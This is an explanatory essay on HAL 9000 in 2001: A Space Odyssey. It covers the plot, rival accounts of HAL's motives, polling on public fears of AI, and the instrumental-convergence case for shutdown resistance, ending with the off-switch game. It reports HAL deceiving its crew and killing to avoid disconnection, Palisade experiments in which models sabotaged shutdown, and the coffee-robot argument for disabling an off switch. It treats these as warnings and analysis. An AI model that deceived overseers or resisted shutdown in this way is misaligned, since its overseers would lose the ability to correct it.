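# HAL 9000 and the Fear of Handing Thinking and Work to Machines

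## What HAL does in the story, and the two fears it contains

HAL 9000 is the fictional computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a 1968 film that Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke's novel of the same title came out a few months later. HAL speaks softly and politely, and during the voyage it kills four of the five astronauts in its care. People still mention HAL when explaining what frightens them about artificial intelligence (AI).

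The story contains two fears that are easy to confuse. One is that a machine will act against its users and prevent them from switching it off. The other is that people will give a machine so much of their work and thinking that they can no longer manage without it.

### The plot

Scientists on the Moon have dug up a black slab that somebody buried there four million years ago. It sends a powerful radio signal toward Jupiter, and the American authorities keep it secret. Eighteen months later the ship Discovery is on its way to Jupiter with two men awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three more in hibernation. HAL knows about the slab, but Bowman and Poole do not.

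HAL controls most of the ship's operations, including the life support that keeps the sleepers alive. It chats with the crew and beats Poole at chess. It asks Bowman what he thinks of the odd secrecy surrounding the mission. Moments later, it announces that a part in the antenna that links the ship to Earth is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a small pod, brings the part in and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the fault. Mission Control then reports that a twin 9000 computer on Earth disagrees with HAL's diagnosis. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

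Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if the part turns out to be working. HAL reads their lips through the window.

When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL takes control of his pod and attacks him with it, and Poole tumbles away into space with his air line cut. When Bowman asks what happened, HAL answers that it doesn't have enough information. Shmoop's *2001*, a study guide to the film, calls this HAL's first outright lie to a human being. Bowman leaves without his helmet in a second pod to fetch Poole, and while he is gone HAL turns off the sleepers' life support. HAL then refuses to let him back in. Bowman opens the emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's door and lets the escaping air throw him across the gap. He climbs into the room that houses HAL's memory and pulls out the modules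 one at a time. HAL pleads with him, tells him it is afraid, and ends by singing "Daisy Bell", a song from its earliest training. A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman finally learns what the mission is for.

The novel changes some of this. The ship is bound for Saturn, the instruction to disconnect HAL comes from Earth, and HAL kills the sleepers by opening the airlocks while Bowman is trying to wake them.

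### Why HAL does it

Clarke's novel attributes HAL's behaviour to conflicting instructions. Its builders made it to gather information and report it truthfully, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it talked to every day. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) quotes the passage in which Clarke describes "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" gradually damaging the machine. HAL starts making mistakes that it cannot recognise. Then the crew threaten to disconnect it. HAL has never been unconscious and doesn't know that one can wake up again, so it takes disconnection for death and defends itself.

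Clarke kept this account in his 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, and added that with the crew dead, HAL would have nobody left to lie to. In the film of the sequel, HAL's designer says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie," a line quoted in Scalar's *2001*, a scholarly note on both films.

Kubrick gave Joseph Gelmis a different explanation in an interview published in *The Film Director as Superstar* and based on meetings in 1968 and letters through 1969. He said HAL had "an acute emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility." He did not mention secret orders. He claimed that most advanced computer theorists expected any machine that was cleverer than people and able to learn from experience to develop fear, love, hate and envy, and he said such a machine could have a nervous breakdown.

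In a colder reading, HAL never breaks down. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2026) finds a machine that ranks its orders, with Mission Control's directives on top, much easier to believe in than one with a conscience. The piece credits this reading to Kubrick, which conflicts with what he told Gelmis, but one line in the film supports it. HAL tells Bowman, through the locked door, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

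These explanations put the blame in different places. Clarke blames the officials who made a truthful machine lie, and he thinks different orders would have saved the crew. In Kubrick's version, the fault lies in the kind of mind HAL has. Better orders would not have helped much, since HAL would have been wrong about something sooner or later. If HAL was only ranking its orders, the fault lies with whoever ranked the mission above the crew's lives. Clarke treats the false alarm about the antenna as a symptom, an error HAL cannot see, while other viewers think HAL lied to cut the ship off from Earth. Guarding against a machine that makes mistakes requires rather different precautions from guarding against one that deceives.

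Kubrick deliberately left HAL's actions unexplained in the film. A copy of a draft script with pages from late 1965, The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, contains the missing explanation. In the draft, Poole asks HAL whether the mission has any purpose beyond exploring the planets, and HAL assures him it does not. After HAL's disconnection, a man named Simonson explains on screen from Earth that the conflict between HAL's "truth programming" and its "instructions to lie" had produced something like a neurosis. He doesn't think anyone can blame HAL too much. Clarke's explanation was therefore in the screenplay before most of the shooting, not added later for readers.

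In *What was HAL?*, a study based on Kubrick's papers, Abrams (2017) describes how Kubrick kept revising the script before, during and after the shoot. Late in the process, he threw out the narration and cut most of the explanatory scenes. Abrams also quotes a letter in which Kubrick asks whether IBM, which was helping the production, knew that "a psychotic computer" was one of the main themes. That sounds closer to the nervous breakdown he described to Gelmis. But Kubrick's letters and interviews are weak evidence about a film from which he deliberately removed the answers, so the question has to stay open.

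HAL's breakdown also owes little to the scientists of the day. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as a field, advised on the film, and David Stork, who edited a book about HAL, holds that only Kubrick and Clarke did more to shape its vision of computing. But Minsky recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that it was an intelligent machine. He did sketch the pods' mechanical hands, which the crew built as he drew them. In another part of the interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, he remembered doubting that talking computers would understand very well what they were saying. Experts helped make HAL seem plausible, but the murders were Kubrick's and Clarke's idea and should not be read as a forecast by AI researchers.

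### The two fears

HAL inspires the first fear by deceiving the crew, killing to avoid disconnection and locking the survivor out. AI researchers take seriously the question of whether a real machine would have reason to resist being switched off, and there is a separate literature on it.

The second fear, which arises before anyone dies, is that people will have no good way to check a machine's judgment. When HAL reports the fault, Bowman and Poole can test the part, but a clean test does not prove much against a computer whose record is supposedly perfect. In the Script Savant draft, Poole runs the test four times, finds nothing, and concludes that the testing gear is probably not sensitive enough. To get a second opinion, the crew have to consult another 9000. Another draft puts the second machine on board. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a page on the director's archive, reproduces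 a scene in which a rival HAL tells Bowman that the first has become "dangerously unreliable" and that he is right to pull the plug, so he still has only another HAL to confirm his decision.

HAL's perfect record deserved less respect than it got, and Dennett calls it the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts a search short when there are too many possibilities to go through. A machine that works this way will sometimes miss the right answer, so it can be extremely reliable but not infallible. Dennett cites Alan Turing making much the same point in 1946.

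The crew also struggle to do without HAL. In the Script Savant draft, Bowman asks Earth to take over the ship's computing by radio, though each message takes about half an hour to arrive. Mission Control is agreeing to study the idea when the antenna fails and the picture fades. The crew's fallback depended on that antenna, which HAL was looking after. Later, when Bowman threatens to disconnect HAL, it warns him that without contact with Earth the ship "will become a helpless derelict." It also cites a rule that the computer must take command if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and decides that Bowman is incapacitated because he is upset.

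HAL's warning that the ship would become a derelict turns out to be wrong. After pulling the modules in the draft, Bowman finds a board marked for emergency manual control and closes the doors himself. In the novel he leaves HAL's automatic functions running, restores contact with Earth by hand and lives aboard alone for months. The ship was designed so that a person could still fly it, more or less. The story therefore better illustrates how hard it is to check a machine one depends on than how impossible it is to live without one.

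Either fear could come true without the other. A loyal HAL could still break down halfway to Jupiter and leave the crew stranded, and a murderous one could do little harm if it ran only the chess board. Both fears apply on Discovery because HAL can kill the hibernating crew members only through the life support that people handed over to it.

### Did HAL commit murder?

Dennett wrote his essay in the 1990s for Stork's book, and the MIT Press republished it in 2020. The essay begins with an industrial accident in Japan, where a malfunctioning robot arm pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. Nobody would call that murder, because murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett asks what a machine would need in order to have one.

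The list includes purposes and beliefs but not emotion, since the law does not let a killer off for feeling nothing. Dennett thinks that fairly ordinary programs already have a minimal form of both purposes and beliefs. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. We make sense of its moves by supposing that it wanted to win and believed certain things about the position. Dennett insists that Deep Blue itself found the winning attack, since none of its designers could have. But Deep Blue could not examine and criticise its own play. Dennett argues that a morally responsible agent needs higher-order intentions, which are beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Believing that the airlock is shut is a first-order state, but suspecting that this belief might be mistaken, or wishing that one worried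 about it less, is a higher-order state.

HAL seems to have plenty of thoughts about its own mental states. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the antenna fault, so it notices that it is puzzled. It also complains of a suspicion it cannot get rid of. The ability to have such thoughts brings with it the ability to deceive others and oneself. When HAL professes enthusiasm for the mission while Bowman is taking it apart, Dennett finds it impossible to tell whether HAL is sincere. He thinks that only a creature capable of sincere enthusiasm could fake it.

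So HAL is the sort of thing that could commit murder. To consider whether it did, Dennett goes through the excuses that courts accept from people. HAL may have gone mad under the strain, which would diminish its responsibility. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, if it left HAL unable to respond to reasons. The excuse he develops furthest is duress. If he had to defend HAL in court, he says, he would argue that Bowman's act was assault, since Bowman removed HAL's memory without destroying it and HAL could in principle have come back. HAL may not have known that. A person who sincerely believes that somebody is about to kill him may fight back, and perhaps HAL was in that position. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it.

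This defence works better for the killing of Poole, who had agreed to disconnect HAL, than for the killing of three sleeping men who had threatened nobody. Dennett leaves open whether HAL is guilty. More usefully, he makes blame depend on whether HAL has higher-order intentions. If it lacks them, the people who built and instructed it are responsible. Clarke had already placed most of the responsibility on them.

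### The terms

Dennett thought a HAL would be extremely hard to make. He thought typing in enough knowledge of the world by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries, and he had more hope for Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that its builders meant to raise among people, like a child. The systems that people now compare with HAL mostly got their knowledge from text.

A *language model* is an AI system that developers first train on large amounts of general text to continue text (*pretraining*), and then train further to follow instructions, which shapes how it behaves (*post-training*). ChatGPT runs on one, and a typical use is to turn an angry email into a polite one. After pretraining alone, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more quiz questions. Post-training gets it to answer "Paris".

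An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, code or a browser. For example, an agent asked to arrange a dentist's appointment checks the calendar, fills in the clinic's form and sends the confirmation. HAL would count as an agent, with the ship's doors and pods as its tools.

*Delegation* means handing all or part of a task or decision to a machine, as when a driver lets the satnav choose the route but still steers the car. *Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or an AI that works through a tax question, to do part of one's remembering or reasoning. *Deskilling* means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. A driver who can't cross his own city without satnav after ten years of using it has lost a skill, and his daughter, who learned to drive with it on, may never have acquired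 that skill.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. A writer who trusts her spell-checker may miss that she typed "form" instead of "from". Poole is a fair example because he blames his test gear before he blames the computer.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, someone opens a video app to learn how to fix a tap and is still watching two hours later, because the company tuned its recommendation system to keep people watching. The app is doing roughly what its makers wanted, but not at all what its user wanted. HAL's situation is similar, since the people who gave HAL its orders were not the crew who had to live with it on Discovery.

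## How HAL became a shorthand for fear of AI, and what people say they fear

Kubrick cut HAL's motive from the film, so anyone who cites HAL in an argument about AI has to supply one. Writers usually quote the moment when Bowman asks HAL to open the pod bay doors and HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," but they give quite different reasons for the refusal.

Newspapers were printing both of the fears in HAL's story some twenty years before the film, according to an Oxford University Press blog post (2018) on press coverage of Turing's computers. One article imagined humans going extinct as the "victims of their own brain products". Papers also expected thinking machines to turn people into "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". John Gaeta, who supervised the visual effects for *The Matrix*, was therefore probably too generous when he called HAL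 "the first mass understanding that artificial intelligence could exist" in a 2018 interview, quoted in BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (2026). HAL gave people a voice and a line to quote for a fear they already had.

### One scene, several morals

Michael Fumento, an attorney and journalist, argued in RealClearMarkets in January 2026 that HAL was not evil, but treated the crew as one more variable and removed them because they threatened the mission. Fumento expects powerful AI systems to treat the off switch as an obstacle in the same way, because a system that is switched off can't finish its task. He still relies on AI for his own work and thinks it will cure or prevent nearly all disease within a decade. His reading fits HAL's remark that the mission is too important to jeopardise. It explains the false alarm about the antenna less well, unless HAL faked it, because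 the alarm did not help the mission.

*AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), a November opinion piece from Common Dreams, presents HAL as almost reassuring compared with today's advanced models, which people may find harder to shut down. Bowman was able to shut HAL down partly because its memory was in one room, where he could reach it with a tool.

Mondaq's *The AI Apocalypse*, a legal commentary from the same year, presents the same fact as reassuring. Bowman won because a human being still had the access, authority and tools to step in. The commentary argues that the secret orders in Clarke's explanation mean HAL was "badly drafted", which a lawyer would call a disclosure case. It proposes that developers publish the ranked principles that bind each model, and that any secret instruction that conflicts with them count as a breach. Independent auditors would test the model against the published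 list, and courts would treat a harmful departure from it as misrepresentation.

Fumento and the Mondaq commentary both rely on experiments in which Palisade Research, a group in Berkeley, found that some AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Fumento explains this as an optimiser removing obstacles to its goal, while the commentary blames badly ordered instructions. Both start from an explanation and use HAL to illustrate it, so the film can't settle their disagreement.

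Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, an October article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, worries about a machine that doesn't understand people. His example is a passenger who asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver doesn't need to be told not to drive through a playground, but nobody could write out every such exception for a machine. The example explains misalignment well but fits HAL rather poorly, because HAL understands the crew well enough to read their lips and work out what they are planning. Rojas partly concedes this, saying that HAL's trouble was conflicting instructions, not unclear ones.

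### HAL and Skynet

Rojas is arguing against a rival image, Skynet, the computer network that the military builds to run its defences in the *Terminator* films. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it launches nuclear weapons at Russia to provoke a counterattack that will kill the operators.

HAL and Skynet both turn on people who want to disconnect them, and differ mainly in scale and manner. Skynet is at war with humanity, whereas HAL kills the people it works with and stays polite throughout. BGR adds that HAL acts without malice, and contrasts it with Ash, the android in *Alien*, who, unlike HAL, has explicit orders to sacrifice the crew if necessary.

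Skynet suits arguments about weapons or extinction, while HAL also suits arguments about handing everyday tasks to machines. BGR, for example, moves directly from HAL to people who use AI as a therapist or let it sift job applications.

### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal went through 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

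- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity (*inhumanity*).
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant (*obsolescence*).
- They hope AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that human beings will stop needing one another (*alienation*).
- They hope AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them (*uprising*).

Control links each hope to its fear. In the description of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes also leave it free not to. HAL's control of the sleepers' life support is an example.

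HAL's revolt clearly fits the fear of an uprising. The matching hope, power over others, fits the crew less well than it fits the officials who used HAL to keep their secret.

The crew's dependence is harder to place. Obsolescence comes closest, since it also begins with the wish for less work, but a dependent worker needs the machine, whereas nobody needs an obsolete worker. Cave describes dependence more directly in the University of Cambridge's *Always on my mind*, saying that every technical advance brings "both power and dependence". With Google Maps we can always find our way, but we have forgotten how to find it by the moss on a tree. There is also a little alienation aboard Discovery, where Poole plays chess with HAL even though Bowman is on the same ship.

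### What people tell pollsters

Columnists think of HAL more readily than the public does. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots. Only 8% gave an answer that Pew classed as robots and science fiction, a category whose examples include *The Terminator* and *2001*.

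Even so, 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June 2026 said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned, a majority for the first time, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

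The most detailed figures on thinking and relationships are a year older. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew survey that asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at four things. More people answered worse than better on all four. The gap was larger for forming meaningful relationships (50% worse, 5% better) and thinking creatively (53% and 16%), and smaller for making difficult decisions (40% and 19%) and solving problems (38% and 29%). Between 16% and 20% were unsure on each question.

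Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports similar majorities on creativity and relationships. This gives Pew's findings some support, though the same polling firm, SSRS, also did Pew's interviews.

Loss of control has been studied less carefully. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from July and August 2025. The question was "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", and one of the issues was "AI dominating humans". That phrase covers HAL, but it could also cover a boss who uses an algorithm to manage workers.

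Three other polls add to the comparison. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) covers its June 2026 question about jobs. Futurism reported on a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* covers technology in general, not just AI.

| What people fear | Share of US adults | Source |
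|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 71% expect it | Pew Research Center |
| AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% believe it | Futurism |
| AI will make people worse at thinking creatively | 53% expect it | Kennedy and colleagues |
| People will get worse at doing things on their own | 51% extremely or very concerned, 31% somewhat | Kennedy and colleagues |
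| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 50% expect it | Kennedy and colleagues |
| AI will dominate humans | 41% extremely or very concerned, 28% somewhat | Verasight |
| A technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |

Most of these rows don't compare directly because some questions asked what people expect and others asked what concerns them. The fairest comparison is between people losing the ability to do things on their own and AI dominating humans, since both questions asked how concerned people were. The share who were strongly concerned was about ten points higher for losing abilities. The gap grows to about thirteen points when the "somewhat concerned" are included, but Pew let people answer "not too concerned" and Verasight did not, so some people with only a faint worry may have told Verasight they were somewhat concerned.

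Answers to an open question from Pew suggest the same thing, without the problem of comparing two pollsters. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections, while 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. Even that 17% includes concerns other than a machine like HAL, since the man Pew quotes to illustrate it was worried that society would be too slow to regulate.

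Fewer people worry about extinction than about more ordinary harms. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, about twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. Talk of extinction has evidently not stopped people worrying about misinformation, though some critics say it distracts them from present harms.

People are also gloomier about AI's effect on others than about its effect on themselves. Among the chatbot users in the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 43% said chatbots helped their own creativity and 22% said they hurt it. The users may be right about themselves and the public too pessimistic, or people may not easily notice their own skills slipping. A poll can't show which explanation is right, because it records only what people believe about their creativity.

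Worry about control also does not depend on knowing much about the machines. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what Americans know about current systems. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The institute decided which answers were correct, and it has a stake in the matter. But if its figures are roughly right, many of the 69% who told Verasight they were concerned cannot be reacting to news of shutdown experiments.

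People use AI despite these fears. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 68% of respondents used it for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Respondents were more willing to let AI assist with some high-stakes decisions than to let it make them alone.

### Does fiction cause the fear?

*2001* can frighten people. The columnist Naidoo (2026) recalls in *Hurtling into the unknown as science fiction becomes fact* that she saw the film in 1968, when she was ten, and was too terrified afterwards to leave her bed at night. It is harder to establish whether films like it shape what adults think about AI.

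Researchers who surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons reported on the political science site Good Authority that only a few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining why they feared letting machines decide whom to kill. Most gave moral or tactical reasons. The researchers suspect that a story changes people's views on policy only if it absorbs them deeply, and that passing references to the Terminator have little effect. But people don't always know where their fears come from, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

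Other researchers have looked for correlations between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tested for one with national survey data in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that it exists. Perhaps surprisingly, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study of visitors to a London film event, found that those who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. *Wall-E* and *Moon* were among the films that seemed to improve attitudes. But people who already like robots presumably watch more films about them, which could also explain the correlation.

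An experiment can test whether a film changes how people think about machines, because the researcher decides who watches what. In one, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. This was linked to a closer sense of connection with such robots, and through it to more willingness to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later. So a film can change how people think about a machine for at least two weeks, and not necessarily by making them more afraid. But the experiment concerned humanoid robots rather than a ship's computer, and willingness to buy one is weak evidence of whether *2001* makes anyone more afraid of being locked out.

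## The case that HAL is a fair warning: why a machine with a goal may resist being switched off

People who fear a machine like HAL can point to an argument that is independent of the film, parts of which were published before Kubrick began shooting. A capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. It need not hate anyone, fear death or be conscious. If the argument is right, a machine that plans well but has been given bad orders should be expected to act roughly as HAL does when it refuses to open the doors.

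### From a bottle factory to a coffee robot

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things people haven't put into it. He cited a program that learned checkers from its own past games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, using tactics that surprised its builders. When such a machine also works faster than people can follow, Wiener warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised people to make certain, before they start such a machine, that they have given it the goal they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it."

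The bottle factory just keeps going, without resisting anybody. In *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, the computer scientist David Dowe likewise imagines systems so fast, and made of such small parts, that people would struggle to turn them off even if the machines did nothing to stop them. Wiener compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't sense how his body is positioned. An operator may be able to pull the plug without knowing whether he should. Bowman and Poole are in much the same position when they test the antenna part and it passes every time.

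I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on German naval codes with Turing, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines. It could therefore design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition that is easy to overlook.

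Good also advised on *2001*. According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, Kubrick called on him while making the film. According to Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, he consulted on it before he moved to America in 1967. Clarke used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL could think, as IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes. None of these accounts describes what Good advised. Virginia Tech's statement that HAL "presumably" owed much to him is a guess, and nobody has shown that his sentence about docile machines had anything to do with HAL's mutiny.

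The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot to explain why a machine would stop a person from turning it off, something Wiener and Good did not explain in these passages. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the same paper, he reasons that the robot plays no more chess once it is switched off. Any action that lets this happen is therefore very bad by the robot's own standards, and it would act to prevent it. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because both mean more chess. He says it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

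Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece on his website, Self-Aware Systems, defines them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the point to friends, while adults had stood up at his lectures to shout at him about it.

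In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) thought "drive" was an unhelpful word because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Most people file a tax return every year without any drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble and get in the way of things they care about. Staying switched on would likewise be an *instrumental goal*, which a machine pursues because it helps with almost any other goal, rather than a *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake.

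Bostrom defended two claims about these goals. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would still tend to share some instrumental goals. If the first thesis is right, nobody can rely on an intelligent machine to work out for itself that it shouldn't kill astronauts. The second, if right, lets people predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal.

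Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, uses an even smaller example, a robot sent to fetch coffee. *You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead*, a forum post on the book, goes through the argument. The robot can't serve the coffee if it is off, so it also has the unstated task of avoiding being switched off. The surest way to do that is to disable the switch. Russell sets this out as a syllogism on one of his lecture slides.

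Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects the trouble to come from fixed objectives that people have put into the machine, and doesn't think the machine has to become conscious and invent its own. People are bad at stating completely what they want, which he thinks is why the third wish in stories about genies always undoes the first two. Switching a machine off would be a similar way to undo a badly stated objective, but the coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off.

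### The steps

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People give a machine a goal that takes some time to reach.
2. The goal turns out to differ from what they really want, or they come to think so, and they decide to stop the machine.
3. The machine can predict the results of its actions, and it chooses the ones most likely to achieve the goal.
4. It foresees that the goal is less likely to be achieved if somebody switches it off.
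5. It has some way of preventing this that costs the goal less than the shutdown would.
6. So it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and it will do so unless something else in its design outweighs that reason.

The result is *shutdown resistance*, meaning anything a system does to prevent or delay people switching it off or replacing it. The term includes acts as mild as asking for ten more minutes and as serious as murder.

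The second step makes the resistance dangerous. If the machine's goal were exactly what people wanted, resisting would only protect them from switching it off by mistake. But the machine resists for the same reason whether its goal is good or bad, and the people at the switch can't easily tell which kind of goal it has.

Some of the other steps fail more often than Omohundro's confident tone suggests. Bostrom more carefully says that machines would care about their own survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions, and he ties this to goals that reach into the future. A program that only has to answer one question has little reason to keep running afterward. He also points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one copy may hardly matter as long as something with the same goal carries on. A coffee robot that has detected a second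 robot already bringing back the cup could let somebody switch it off, because the coffee would still arrive.

The fifth step limits how far a machine would go. Fighting people is risky, and a robot that fights them so it can fetch a coffee will probably lose the chance to fetch any more. Often the best way for a machine to stay switched on is to do good work and give nobody a reason to switch it off. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that a well-behaved machine may be safe or may be behaving well only because that serves its goal for now.

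### How well HAL fits

HAL's priorities fit the warning best. HAL puts the mission above the crew, and the mission is a goal that officials on Earth gave it.

The timing of HAL's attacks also fits. HAL kills nobody until it learns, by reading the crew's lips, that they may disconnect it. It then attacks Poole while he is outside the ship, before anyone has tried to switch it off. Russell expects capable machines to take pre-emptive steps like this to secure an objective. Killing the sleeping crew members, which Dennett's plea of self-defence covers badly, also makes sense on these terms, because anyone Bowman managed to wake could have helped him pull out HAL's modules. HAL stays polite throughout, as one might expect if the crew have become an obstacle to it rather than an enemy.

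Kubrick and Clarke both gave HAL more of an inner life than the argument requires. None of the six steps depends on HAL having a breakdown or being terrified of dying. A HAL in perfect working order, with no feelings and no voice, would have had the same reason to keep Bowman outside. This is less comforting than either man's story, because an engineer could at least hope to repair a neurosis.

HAL's pleading is weak evidence about whether it feels fear. A machine that could predict Bowman's reactions might tell him it was afraid only because people sometimes stop when they hear a frightened voice.

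Unlike the machine in the argument, Clarke's HAL wants to survive for its own sake, because it takes disconnection for death. It would have refused to be disconnected even if Mission Control had offered to let the twin 9000 on Earth run the ship by radio. A HAL that cared only about the mission would have compared that arrangement, with its half-hour delays, to staying in control, and might have agreed to be disconnected. It might also have overestimated how much the mission needed it, since Bowman reaches his destination with HAL disconnected.

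The false alarm about the antenna is still hard to explain, since a planner with the goal of staying switched on would be unlikely to invite suspicion by reporting a nonexistent fault.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 broadcast, Turing supposed that people might keep clever machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) quotes the remark and works out when a machine would let people switch it off.

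Their game has a human, a robot and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth some amount *U* to the human, and *U* is negative if it would harm her. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know *U*. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. On average this yields E[*U*], the possible values of *U* weighted by how likely the robot thinks each one is.
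- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans and waiting. She then lets it go ahead or presses the switch. If she never misjudges, she allows only actions that are good for her, so deferring yields E[max(*U*, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by zero.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 0.6 chance that they are rubbish and its owner wants them gone (*U* = +10), and a 0.4 chance that she needs them (*U* = −10). Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Giving her the chance to switch it off first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot in exactly the cases where it would do harm. A working switch is therefore better for both the robot and its owner.

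Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information, which can't hurt a rational decision-maker. This works only because her choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to defer to her.

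Real people make mistakes, so suppose the owner misjudges with probability *e*, whether the papers are rubbish or needed. She then lets the robot throw out rubbish only 1 − *e* of the time, and papers she needs *e* of the time. Deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. Above that, a robot whose only goal is her good will act without consulting her, and sometimes it would be right to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

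Whether the robot defers depends as much on its own confidence as on its owner's reliability. If it is certain that *U* is +10, it gets 10 by acting and also 10 by deferring to a faultless owner, so it gains nothing by asking. If she errs with probability *e*, deferring yields 10 − 10*e* on average, and the robot does worse by asking. When the robot is unsure but favours acting, it defers only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure of itself will defer only to somebody who errs less than once in a hundred times.

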